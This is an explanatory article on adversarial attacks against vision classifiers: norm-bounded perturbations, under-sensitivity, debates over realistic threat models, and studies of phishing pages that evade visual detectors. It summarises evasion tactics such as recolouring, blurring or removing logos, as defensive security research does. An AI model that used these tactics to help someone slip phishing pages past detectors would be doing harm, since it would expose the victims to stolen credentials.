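# Standard adversarial attacks on vision models, real attackers, and how to measure under-sensitivity

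## What are standard adversarial attacks, and what is under-sensitivity?

An adversarial attack on a vision model is a deliberate change to an image that makes the model err. In the most studied form, the change is so slight that a person can hardly tell the two images apart, yet the model's answer switches from right to wrong. Under-sensitivity is the opposite fault and has drawn less attention. An under-sensitive model gives the same answer even after the image has changed so much that it plainly shows something else.

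In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" after finding barely visible changes that made AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, label several different photographs "ostrich". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a quick way to compute such changes and an explanation of why they work. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the reverse fault, which they call excessive invariance.

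### Classifiers, norms and the standard attack

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 values in total, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. An image classifier is a function f that takes such a list x and returns a confidence for each possible class. The confidences lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the class with the highest confidence is the prediction. Training adjusts the function's internal weights to lower a loss L(x, y), which is large when f assigns low confidence to the correct class y. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that confidence, which is about 0.01 when the confidence is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

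Calling a change small requires a measure of its size, called a norm. If δ is the list of changes to the pixel values, its ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one. Its ℓ∞ norm, or max-norm, is the largest absolute value among its entries. The two norms can give very different values for the same change. Shifting every value of the photograph above by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of only 0.03 but an ℓ2 norm of about 12, while changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 under both.

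A standard attack starts from a given, correctly classified image x with label y and searches for the δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where ε, the norm bound, is the largest change allowed. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found essentially these rules, often unstated, in well over fifty papers on defences. Szegedy's group had posed the problem the other way round, as a search for the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a chosen label. Norms remain the common currency: *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) still states its guarantee as an ℓ2 radius within which the predicted class cannot change.

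Nobody can try every δ, so most attacks follow the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, adding ε to every pixel value whose gradient entry is positive and subtracting ε where the entry is negative. With ε = 0.25, this step made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images from MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

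They attribute this success to networks behaving in a largely linear way, since small changes to the inputs of a linear model add up. If a model has n inputs and weights of average size m, changing each input by ε, with the sign matched to its weight, changes the score by εmn. The effect on the score therefore grows with n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the change stays at ε.

Projected gradient descent is a stronger attack that takes many small steps. After each step, it projects the image back into the permitted region, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping any value that is more than ε from its original. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses were close together, which led them to conjecture that no attack using gradients alone would do much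 better. The search is still approximate, so a failed attack does not prove that no harmful δ exists. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

Attacks also differ in aim and in access. An untargeted attack on an image of a cat succeeds if the model gives any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack must produce a label the attacker chose, such as "dog". A white-box attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients directly, while a black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's answers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses this division in its taxonomy of attacks (NIST, 2025). Denying attackers access to the internals gives limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Szegedy and colleagues found that many of theirs also fooled networks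 trained on entirely separate data.

The best-known defence is adversarial training, which means training on images altered by a standard attack. Each training step finds a δ that raises the loss, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The resulting model is called "robust", which here means only that norm-limited changes seldom flip its prediction. In the 2014 experiments, adversarial training cut the error on one-step attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues trained against the multi-step attack and kept accuracy above 89% on MNIST and at 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs, under the strongest attacks they tried. Those figures are now dated, but the method carried over to larger images and newer designs. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) used adversarially trained networks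 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, at an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255.

### Two ways to be wrong about a change

The norm bound relies on the assumption that a change within ε leaves the true label unchanged. Without this assumption, the true label must come from another source, which the literature calls the oracle and which is usually a human judge. With an oracle, we can check whether any change to a correctly classified image changed the true label and whether it changed the prediction.

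| | Prediction stays the same | Prediction changes |
|---|---|---|
| **True label stays the same** | Correct: the classifier ignores an irrelevant change | Over-sensitivity; the altered image is a perturbation-based adversarial example |
| **True label changes** | Under-sensitivity; the altered image is an invariance-based adversarial example | Correct, provided the new prediction matches the new label |

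A standard attack looks for images in the top right cell. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the bottom left cell. It uses an oracle O that returns an image's class, or "garbage" if the image shows nothing recognisable. An altered image x* is an invariance-based adversarial example for x if the model gives both images the same label (f(x*) = f(x)), the oracle assigns x* a different class from x (O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is not garbage), and the change is within a set limit (‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε). In the paper's illustration, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but an under-sensitive model still labels it "3".

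The garbage verdict excludes images that have merely become unreadable, and the norm bound excludes unrelated images. Without the bound, one could take a picture of an 8, find an unrelated digit that the model mistakes for an 8, and present that digit as an altered version of the first picture. Jacobsen and colleagues set no such bound, and they also allow the comparison to use a layer inside the network instead of the final prediction.

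Their unbounded version shows that over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity are properties of a change from one image to another, so which fault is present depends on the starting image. Suppose people call an image a dog and the model calls it a cat. If the starting image was a correctly classified dog, this is over-sensitivity, because the prediction changed while the true label stayed the same. If it was a correctly classified cat, this is under-sensitivity, because the true label changed and the prediction didn't.

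A classifier can be robust to standard attacks and still be under-sensitive. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. No standard attack can change its prediction, so it is perfectly robust in the sense above, but it is useless and as under-sensitive as a classifier can be.

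### A model with two pixels

In a simple example, a model gives an image with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, a score of 3x₁ + 4x₂ and labels it "cat" when the score exceeds 3.2. The image (0.5, 0.5) shows a cat and scores 3.5, so the model labels it correctly.

The gradient of the score is (3, 4) at every point. A step of ℓ2 length 0.1 in that direction adds (0.06, 0.08) to the image and raises the score by 0.5, more than any other step of that length. The opposite step lowers the score to 3.0, which flips the prediction. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel can change by up to ε, so with ε = 0.1 the step that raises the score most is (0.1, 0.1), which raises it by 0.7. The fast gradient sign method takes this ℓ∞ step.

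A step along (4, −3), at right angles to the gradient, leaves the score unchanged, however long the step is. Adding (4, −3) to the pixel values raises the score by 3 × 4 = 12 through the first pixel and lowers it by 4 × 3 = 12 through the second. For example, moving from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.2) makes the first pixel much brighter and the second darker, but the score is still exactly 3.5, even though this step is five times as long as the one that flipped the prediction.

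Real images have many more such directions. An image with d values has one gradient direction and d − 1 independent directions at right angles to it, or 150,527 for the photograph described earlier. Balasubramanian and colleagues give the general argument. Along any curve of constant confidence, the rate of change of confidence is zero. That rate equals the inner product of the gradient and the direction of travel, so the two must be at right angles. In a deep network the gradient changes direction from point to point, so a straight step at right angles to it keeps the confidence steady only over a short distance.

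Most of this insensitivity is desirable in a classifier. A cat that moves a little to the left, or sits partly behind a chair, is still a cat. Jacobsen and colleagues call changes that preserve the oracle's label nuisance perturbations, and changes that alter it semantic perturbations. We can't tell the two apart from the model's weights alone, because the difference depends on the oracle's rule. If the oracle's rule is "cat" for any score above 3.2, the model's insensitivity to the change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.2) is correct. If the rule is "cat, unless the first pixel exceeds 0.7", the model is under-sensitive to that same change.

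In a toy problem, one can write down the oracle. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) studies a linear model in which the true label is defined as the input's position along one known direction. Moving the input at right angles to that direction never changes the label, so over-sensitivity can be measured cleanly as the largest change in output that such a movement of a given size can cause. There is no such formula for photographs, and norms are a poor substitute. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of ℓ2 norm 19, and compared it with a random perturbation of the same norm. They also proved that constructing a distance under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class would be as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because the nearest labelled image would then always give the right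 answer. For their own experiments, they relied on human judges and counted a label as changed when more than 70% of them agreed on a new one.

### Level sets, linear paths and two meanings of "disconnected"

A classifier's level set for class j at confidence p contains every input that receives exactly confidence p for that class. The superlevel set contains every input that receives at least p. In the two-pixel model, using the score instead of confidence, the level set at 3.5 is the straight line through (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.2), and the superlevel set is that line plus everything on its brighter side.

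The linear path between two images x₁ and x₂ consists of their weighted averages, λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂, with λ running from 0 to 1. The image halfway along looks like a double exposure. In the two-pixel model, if two images have the same score, every image on the linear path between them has that score too. This isn't guaranteed in a deep network, which can assign two images to the same class with high confidence but have almost no confidence in that class for the averages between them.

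These definitions are needed because researchers have described standard attacks as disconnected in two unrelated senses. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the standard rules are "difficult to connect with realistic adversarial action spaces", meaning that they match neither the aims nor the options of people who attack deployed systems. Balasubramanian and colleagues report a geometric disconnection: when an image is altered so that a model assigns it a chosen class, the model's confidence in that class does not stay high along the straight line from the altered image to a real image of that class. "Disconnected" is looser here than in topology, where it would also rule out curved paths.

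Neither claim implies the other. If a classifier kept its confidence high along every such linear path, a thief trying to get past a camera would have no new reason to limit himself to changes of 8/255 per pixel value. And if thieves started using norm-limited attacks, an existing network's confidence along the path between any two images would not change.

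## Why do standard attacks not match what real attackers want and can do?

Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. The change can be any size, and the attacker can also make the image from scratch. Because the definition depends on an attacker, they set out what we need to know about attackers before we can call a system secure: whether they want one particular error or any error, how much they know about the model, and which images they can submit. It also matters who moves first. Attackers who must commit to a method before the defender trains the model are at a disadvantage, because the defender can collect samples of their images and train on them. The standard rules usually have the defender move first, which is harder for the defence. In spam filtering, the two sides keep taking turns.

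Most of the argument depends on which images attackers can submit, especially whether they choose their starting image or must work with a given one. Gilmer and colleagues sort the possibilities into five "action spaces".

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given image, changed so that a person can't tell it from the original | They found no compelling one |
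| Content-preserving perturbation | A given image, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Any image that looks real to a person | A banned person passing a face recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Any image that carries a certain content | An advertisement sent as image spam |
| Unconstrained input | Any image at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

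The pirate has to get the boxing match past software that compares streams with the copyrighted original. His viewers know they are watching a copy and will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of a television screen, so he has no reason to hide the changes. Pirates already use these tricks. The guards at the entrance don't know every face on the blacklist, so a disguise only has to look like a real, mostly uncovered face. The group can also send whichever member gets through most easily. The spammer composes the picture from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with, and the phone thief can work with nobody watching.

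Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where attackers would need their change to be undetectable (the first row of the table) and found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps attackers, for example by making an attack easier to deny or slower to discover. But attackers who can't make an invisible change can usually make a visible one or start from a different image. Gilmer and colleagues describe their scenarios as sketches and don't claim to know all the relevant facts about the systems.

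Ad blocking is a strong counterexample. In *AdVersarial*, which appeared within months, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) studied ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance, and replied that the standard threat model is "entirely appropriate" there. The ad blocker runs in the user's browser, so an advertising network can download it and inspect the classifier. It has to get a specific advertisement through and can't keep trying new ones until the classifier misses one. It also wants users to notice nothing. Carlini (2021), in slides about attacks on real systems, also says that ad blocking involves a real system and a realistic threat model, but notes that norm-bounded changes "don't matter" for malware.

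This reply holds for the starting image and for access to the model. It is weaker on indistinguishability, because the user has never seen the unaltered advertisement and can't compare the two. The altered version only has to look normal and still sell the product, so this case is closer to the second and third rows of the table than to the first. A standard attack is still a sensible tool for this attacker, which can't be said for most of the scenarios in the defence papers.

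### Norms and what people see

Even if attackers needed an undetectable change, a norm bound would be a poor way to express that need. A small enough norm guarantees that nobody can see the change, but many changes with a large norm are also hard to see, and the standard rules forbid them.

Moving a whole image by one pixel, an example from Gilmer and colleagues, can produce a change with a large norm that hardly anyone would notice. If a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is black on the left and white on the right, moving it one pixel to the right turns one column of 224 pixels from white to black, which changes 672 values by 1 each. The ℓ∞ norm of the change is 1, about 32 times the usual bound of 8/255. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of 672, or about 26, more than double what it would be if every value in the photograph changed by 8/255.

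Raising ε enough to allow such shifts also allows changes that anyone can see. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce photographs, made by Wang and Bovik, that all lie at the same ℓ2 distance from a reference image. Some look nearly identical to it and others look badly damaged. Whether a person detects a change also depends on how long they look and whether they have a reason to look closely, which a norm doesn't measure.

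### The stop sign and other easier attacks

Papers on defences often motivate the standard attack with the example of someone altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. This attacker doesn't need to be subtle. He could cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle, whereas a subtle pattern takes expertise and may fail on the model in the car.

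Gilmer and colleagues point out that car makers already have to deal with signs that blow down in the wind, junctions that lack a sign they should have, and people wearing T-shirts with road signs printed on them. A car that can cope with these is also partly protected against an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone should want a classifier that resists tiny changes but does worse on ordinary stop signs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend research on norm-bounded attacks but concede in a footnote that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

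Other popular scenarios have similar weaknesses, because fooling only the classifier gains an attacker little if a person checks the result, and the attacker has little need for subtlety if nobody does. A driver could print a licence plate that traffic cameras misread, but a person may review the footage, and anyone who gets the ticket by mistake can challenge it in court. A clear spray that makes the plate overexpose in photographs would also defeat the reviewer. A forger could alter a cheque so that a cash machine reads a larger amount, but a bank teller who compares the image with the transaction would reverse the payment. An intruder posing as someone on a list of permitted visitors would do better with a good prosthetic mask, which also deceives the guard, than with patterned glasses that deceive only the camera.

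The simplest alternative is what Gilmer and colleagues call the test-set attack, in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed is open to this attack because each makes some errors on its test set, the ordinary images held back to measure accuracy. They cite eleven papers whose defences increase that error, which makes the attack easier than on the undefended model.

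People with no apparent expertise have fooled an image classifier for fun. Users of "Not Hotdog", a phone app that judges whether a photograph contains a hot dog, posted its mistakes on Twitter. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce several, including photographs of a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

The test-set attack works only if the attacker is free to choose the image. An advertising network that has to show a particular advertisement can't use it, and neither can an intruder who has only his own face.

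### Goodfellow's dissent

Gilmer and most of his co-authors conclude that a defence which raises ordinary error should count as making a system less secure, and that a classifier which errs over a larger volume of the possible inputs should be easier to attack. Ian Goodfellow, another co-author, disagrees in a subsection under his own name. He thinks the volume of errors is mostly irrelevant, and that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether different models share them and whether an attacker can repeat them.

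His example is the fast gradient sign method. It produces one altered version of each image, so the altered images together occupy no volume in the space of possible images. An undefended model still gets most of them wrong, and an attacker knows in advance how to compute them.

Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating the conditions in which they will run. If a share q of the inputs comes from attackers, the expected error is

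(1 − q) × (ordinary error) + q × (error under attack).

In the comparison that accompanies his argument, one defended model beats an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time and stay within the norm bound. A second defended model withstands attacks better than the undefended one but is not the best choice at any value of q.

The following year, Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, took the test-set attack further. An attacker who has found one error can submit the same image again and again. If the classifier errs on a share r of ordinary images, finding the first error takes 1/r attempts on average. Over m submissions, the share of errors is then roughly

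(m − 1/r) / m.

An attacker who makes 10,000 submissions to a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate needs about 50 attempts to find an error. The attacker then submits the same misclassified input for the other 9,950, which brings the total error rate to 99.51%. To limit that total to 5%, the classifier's ordinary error rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000. Goodfellow suspects that this is impossible for many tasks, because some inputs are so ambiguous that even the best possible classifier would err more often.

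This calculation is evidence against both camps. Adversarial training doesn't lower r and often raises it. Goodfellow's co-authors advise reducing ordinary error and the total volume of errors, but this only delays the attacker. Making the classifier's answers random doesn't help much either if the probabilities stay fixed, since the attacker can look for an image that the classifier usually gets wrong. As a direction for research rather than a working defence, Goodfellow proposes models that keep changing after deployment, so that an error found today may be gone tomorrow.

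Repeated attempts are a greater threat when failure carries less risk. Someone who keeps returning to a guarded entrance in different patterned glasses risks arrest, so a low error rate on altered faces deters attackers unless they can buy the same system and practise at home. A propagandist trying to get a fake photograph past a detector can upload many candidates from anonymous accounts at no risk, and needs only one to pass. A classifier that is adequate for the entrance could therefore be useless against the propagandist. Although Goodfellow rejects his co-authors' remedy, his examples support their main demand that researchers describe the attacker before choosing a measure of security.

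### A robust model with a changed background

Gilmer and colleagues tested their argument on the leading robust model for MNIST, which Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel value. Other researchers had repeatedly failed to break it within that limit. The test represents an attacker who wants to post compromising pictures of someone on social media without triggering a filter. The pictures must still clearly show the person, but they can look edited. Likewise, the MNIST digit must stay readable.

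One attack left the digit alone and changed only the background. It could change any pixel except those brighter than 0.7 and those within two horizontal or vertical steps of such a pixel. The model's robustness fell to 0%. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle, trying again until the model made an error. It took a median of 6 queries and used no knowledge of the model's weights, design or training data.

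The altered images are so far from the originals that a norm ball large enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits. Better defences against norm-bounded changes are therefore unlikely to stop these attacks.

Neither attack disproves the defence's claim, which was never meant to cover changes above 0.3. Carlini and colleagues state as a rule that an attack outside the stated threat model is useful research but doesn't refute the defence. It is also easier to separate a white digit from a black background than to decide which parts of a photograph are unimportant. The result dates from 2018, and nobody seems to have repeated the exact test on a newer model. Still, it shows that a model can do very well under the standard rules and fail completely against someone who draws lines on the picture.

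### Why researchers kept the norm bound

The norm bound is very useful in practice because the tester can reuse the original label, without a human judge, as long as changes within ε don't affect the true label. Gilmer and colleagues call this label propagation. It lets a computer generate and mark any number of test cases, but only for images very close to ones people have already labelled.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended the norm-bounded attack as an easy-to-score toy problem, and they hoped that its solutions would work for other problems. By 2018 the most successful solution was adversarial training, but its benefits didn't seem to extend to other threat models. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) observe that researchers test most defences with the same attack they used to develop them.

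Small changes are worth studying for reasons unrelated to crime, and Gilmer and colleagues criticize only papers that claim to improve security. Carlini and colleagues describe two such reasons: to measure how far machine vision falls short of human vision, and to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search might find it. An online discussion titled *Unsolved research problems vs real world threat models* raises the possibility that some researchers see small changes as a research problem but present them as a security problem because they think this will help get their papers accepted.

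### The unrestricted contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without the norm bound. Defenders would submit a model that labels any image "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains. Attackers would get the model's full code and weights and could submit any image that unambiguously showed a bird or a bicycle. An attacker would win if all the human judges agreed on the label and the model confidently gave the other one.

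A model that always abstained would never be wrong, so the rules required each model to classify at least 80% of a private set of clean images correctly. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money, and successful attackers would get the other half. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* explains that human judges make it possible to accept arbitrary images. They also make the contest slower and more expensive than a norm-bounded test, and the organisers planned to limit each team to ten attacks a day.

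Before opening the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. One moved and rotated the images, another searched within an ℓ∞ bound, and another within an ℓ2 bound. The contest's code repository, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, lists the results. The figures below are accuracies when a model may abstain on a fifth of the images.

| Model | Task | Moved and rotated | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ2 attack |
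|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry-style robust model | Two MNIST digits | 0% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Undefended network trained on ImageNet | Bird or bicycle | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended network trained on birds and bicycles | Bird or bicycle | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Qin and Uesato's submission | Bird or bicycle | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted their model in December 2019 and claimed to have solved the warm-up. In April 2020 the organisers wrote that they were verifying the claim and preparing to launch the full contest, but the launch doesn't appear to have happened. The open-source software index Ecosyste.ms lists the repository under the account of the funder Open Philanthropy and dates its last code change to 17 September 2020. Good First Issue's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* page, updated in December 2025, gives the same date.

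So nobody knows whether the winning model would have survived 90 days of attackers who were free to adapt to it. Perfect scores against three known attacks are weak evidence that it would, and Brown and colleagues had expected defences to overfit to the warm-up. The *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) also dropped the usual restriction to small changes, to evaluate current defences more reliably.

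### Does failure under a small norm predict failure elsewhere?

The standard test has no working replacement, and the case for it rests largely on an argument from Carlini and colleagues. They accept that norm-bounded attacks don't match real threats, and that a model that withstands these attacks may still fail against a realistic attacker. But they argue that a model that fails against them will "almost certainly" fail against a realistic attacker too. If so, the standard test can still identify vulnerable models, even though passing it proves little.

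The argument certainly holds when a realistic attacker can submit every image that a norm-bounded attacker can, along with many others, and knows as much about the model. Any harmful image within the norm bound is then also available to the realistic attacker. The advertising network comes close to meeting these conditions because it controls the image file and can inspect the classifier.

Many attackers don't have that much control. Someone standing in front of a camera can't set individual pixel values, and the lighting and angle alter any pattern they wear. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues examined machine learning systems with millions of users and had full access to them. They report that most relevant attackers can't make small changes to a model's input. If a classifier fails under small-norm changes, it has a weakness, but these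 attackers may not be able to exploit it. The rest of the system may also stop them. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeed on the first try, even if they know the system thoroughly, so they recommend cutting off anyone who submits several bad inputs.

The warm-up results are a small test of the same inference. Under the ℓ∞ attack, the two undefended networks had accuracies of 1.6% and 2.5%. When the images were shifted and rotated instead, one network still scored 92.2% and the other 49.5%, a difference that couldn't be predicted from their similar ℓ∞ results. A determined person could mount a much stronger attack than a fixed list of shifts and rotations, so these results don't refute Carlini and colleagues, but they suggest that the inference needs checking for each kind of attacker.

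The prediction that a classifier will "almost certainly" fail may also be true regardless of how it does on the norm-bounded test. If attackers can choose any image and try as often as they like, the test-set attack defeats every classifier that makes some ordinary errors, even one that withstands small changes.

Robustness to small-norm changes does not, however, show that a model is safe against real attackers. The MNIST model, published in 2017, withstood years of attacks within its bound of 0.3 but failed against a randomly drawn line. Evtimov and colleagues argue that attackers of deployed systems don't have to keep to small changes, so no known defence against small changes guarantees protection against the attacks they are most likely to use.

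## What do attacks on deployed vision systems show?

Phishing lets us check Gilmer and colleagues' reasoning about attackers against real attacks. A phishing page imitates a well-known company's website to steal passwords or card details. Some security companies now use image models to recognise these imitations, which gives criminals a financial motive to get past the models. Researchers have collected thousands of phishing pages that got past them.

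*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes one such detector, a commercial system that compares each web page with stored pages of the brands it protects. If the page is identical to a stored one, the system treats it as genuine. Otherwise, it calculates its confidence that the page imitates one of the brands. It classes the page as phishing if the confidence is high and as harmless if it is low, since the page may belong to a company the system doesn't know. Human analysts review the pages in between. Operators set the thresholds to avoid false alarms, so many phishing pages get through.

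A phisher needs a page that visitors still associate with the brand but the model doesn't, so the attack exploits over-sensitivity. Like a spammer, the phisher can build the image from scratch, so the change doesn't have to be small.

### What phishers changed

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, collected 451,514 phishing pages that imitated 270 brands and were reported between July 2021 and July 2023. They retrained published research detectors on a common set of brand images. Even among pages that imitated brands in that set, the six detectors that processed the full collection missed about a third on average.

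Ji and colleagues then drew 1,000 missed pages at random for each of the six detectors and examined all 6,000 by hand. For the four detectors that rely on logos, they divided the misses into pages whose logo closely resembled the real one and pages with a visible change.

| Detector | Logo close to the real one | Visible change | Most common visible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhishIntention | 44.5% | 55.5% | Outdated logo (15.4%) |
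| Phishpedia | 26.4% | 73.6% | Outdated logo (19.4%) |
| Involution | 24.0% | 76.0% | Text added to the image (15.3%) |
| PhishZoo | 64.9% | 35.1% | Text added to the image (7.9%) |

Other visible changes included removing the logo, recolouring it, moving it and changing its background. Some changes may not have been meant to evade detection. A phisher who used an outdated logo may just have copied an old version of the site, and the page got through because the detector had no picture of that version.

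Any norm-limited attacks would be among the pages with a convincing logo. Ji and colleagues suspect that some of these logos were deliberately adjusted, because many scored slightly below the detector's threshold for a match. One Facebook logo looked authentic but had changes in areas that may have affected the model's decision.

The table overstates how many misses could be due to such adjustments. In 17.3% of Involution's misses, the logo was convincing but the detector looked for it in the wrong place. PhishIntention also requires a page to ask for login details, so it can miss a page with a perfect logo. After setting aside pages that failed checks of this kind, Ji and colleagues had 28 of PhishIntention's 1,000 misses left to examine for a logo-matching problem, 67 for Involution and 206 for Phishpedia. They had 633 for PhishZoo, but it also flagged 94% of legitimate pages as phishing,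 so little can be inferred from its misses.

Even the remaining cases don't show that anyone used a standard attack. Most of Phishpedia's 206 logos had a similarity score between 0.6 and the threshold of 0.83, a range wide enough to include redrawn or resized logos. Nobody can measure how much each phisher changed the logo, because the starting image is unknown.

In an earlier study, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics against machine learning systems, and that practitioners therefore give little priority to defences against adversarial examples. A security company gave the researchers about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 on which its deployed commercial detector had been uncertain. The vast majority looked unlike anything in the detector's training data, according to the researchers' conference slides.

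Two researchers examined 100 pages more closely and tried to infer how each had evaded the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints their counts. The most common tactic was changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), followed by blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Another 16 pages left out the company's name, 13 had no visual logo, 11 had a stretched logo and 8 had a patterned background. The counts total more than 100 because some pages combined several tactics.

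None of these tactics requires a gradient, but the researchers relied on their own judgement to code them. Yuan and colleagues point out that confirming a phisher's strategy would mean asking the phisher. They also had no access to the commercial detector, so they couldn't test whether, for instance, the blurred logo caused the evasion.

The sample may also favour crude attacks, because the company supplied pages on which its detector was uncertain. A phisher who used gradients successfully could have made the detector so confident that a page was harmless that no analyst would have looked at it. Yuan and colleagues call the 9,000 pages false negatives, but the most successful evasions are the least likely to be among them.

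The collection by Ji and colleagues avoids this gap because banks, internet providers and security companies supplied the pages regardless of how a detector had scored them. But the phishers weren't trying to beat the research models used in the test, so a perturbation tailored to a commercial product might have had no effect on those models. Visible changes were common in both studies, but neither study can show that hidden ones are rare.

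### What the victims notice

A phishing page that gets past the detector is useless if it puts off every visitor, so subtlety still has some value. To find out how much, Yuan and colleagues asked 470 people in the United States to judge screenshots of legitimate and phishing pages. Half of them saw ordinary phishing pages, while the other half saw ones that had evaded a detector, including some of the 100 real ones.

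The researchers also made their own evasive pages, using four kinds of change. Three kinds fooled people about as often as ordinary phishing pages did, but people noticed the fourth, added typing errors, much more often.

| Change to the phishing page | Share of judgements that recognised it as phishing |
|---|---|
| Typing errors that affect the brand name | 87% |
| Typing errors elsewhere | 83% |
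| New background with a rough transition to the rest of the page | 57% |
| New background with a smooth transition | 46% |
| Extra images at the foot of a short page | 58% |
| Extra images at the foot of a long page | 27% |

These results are strong evidence against using a norm as a proxy for what people notice. People caught typing errors, which change the pixels of a few letters, far more often than new backgrounds, which can change most of the screen. Where a change appears also matters, because visitors to a long page had to scroll down to see the extra images.

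The table describes human perception, not the weaknesses of vision models, because the study's detector for these pages reads their code and ignores their appearance. Participants also knew they were looking for phishing, so people browsing normally would probably catch fewer pages.

People recognised the real pages that had evaded the commercial detector as phishing more easily than they recognised ordinary phishing pages. Phishers therefore seem to lose some victims when they evade the detector, which gives them a reason to prefer subtler changes, though not necessarily small ones.

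Draganovic and colleagues didn't tell their 126 participants that the study was about phishing. They used real pages that had fallen between the commercial system's two thresholds. Most of the pages the company supplied were poorly made, but some closely resembled the sites they imitated, and the researchers deliberately included both kinds. Some pages deceived nearly everyone, including participants with computing expertise, while others deceived few. Yuan and colleagues object that participants who don't know a study's purpose may give unreliable answers, and that this study had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison. The study still confirms that a page can evade a commercial image model and deceive people.

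### Small perturbations against visible edits

Ji and colleagues studied pages that phishers had made, and also tested how much different logo changes help a page evade detection. They took screenshots of genuine pages from 110 brands, altered only the logos, and paired the screenshots with misspelt web addresses. A working detector should flag every such page, because it looks like the brand's site but has the wrong address.

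| Logo | Phishpedia flags | PhishIntention flags |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 59.8% | 21.5% |
| Projected gradient descent | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Rotated | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Font replaced | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Colour changed | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |

The two standard attacks reduced Phishpedia's detection rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, while changing the logo's colour reduced it by 50 points and removing the logo by 56. PhishIntention showed the same pattern, although it flagged few pages to begin with. The most damaging of the five perturbation methods tested, which uses a separate image model to generate near-invisible changes, lowered Phishpedia's detection rate to 52.7%, still far above the rate for a recoloured logo.

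Visible changes don't always work, however. Rotating or rescaling the logo made almost no difference. An attacker has to know or guess which edits matter, but trying a few colours and fonts takes no expertise in machine learning.

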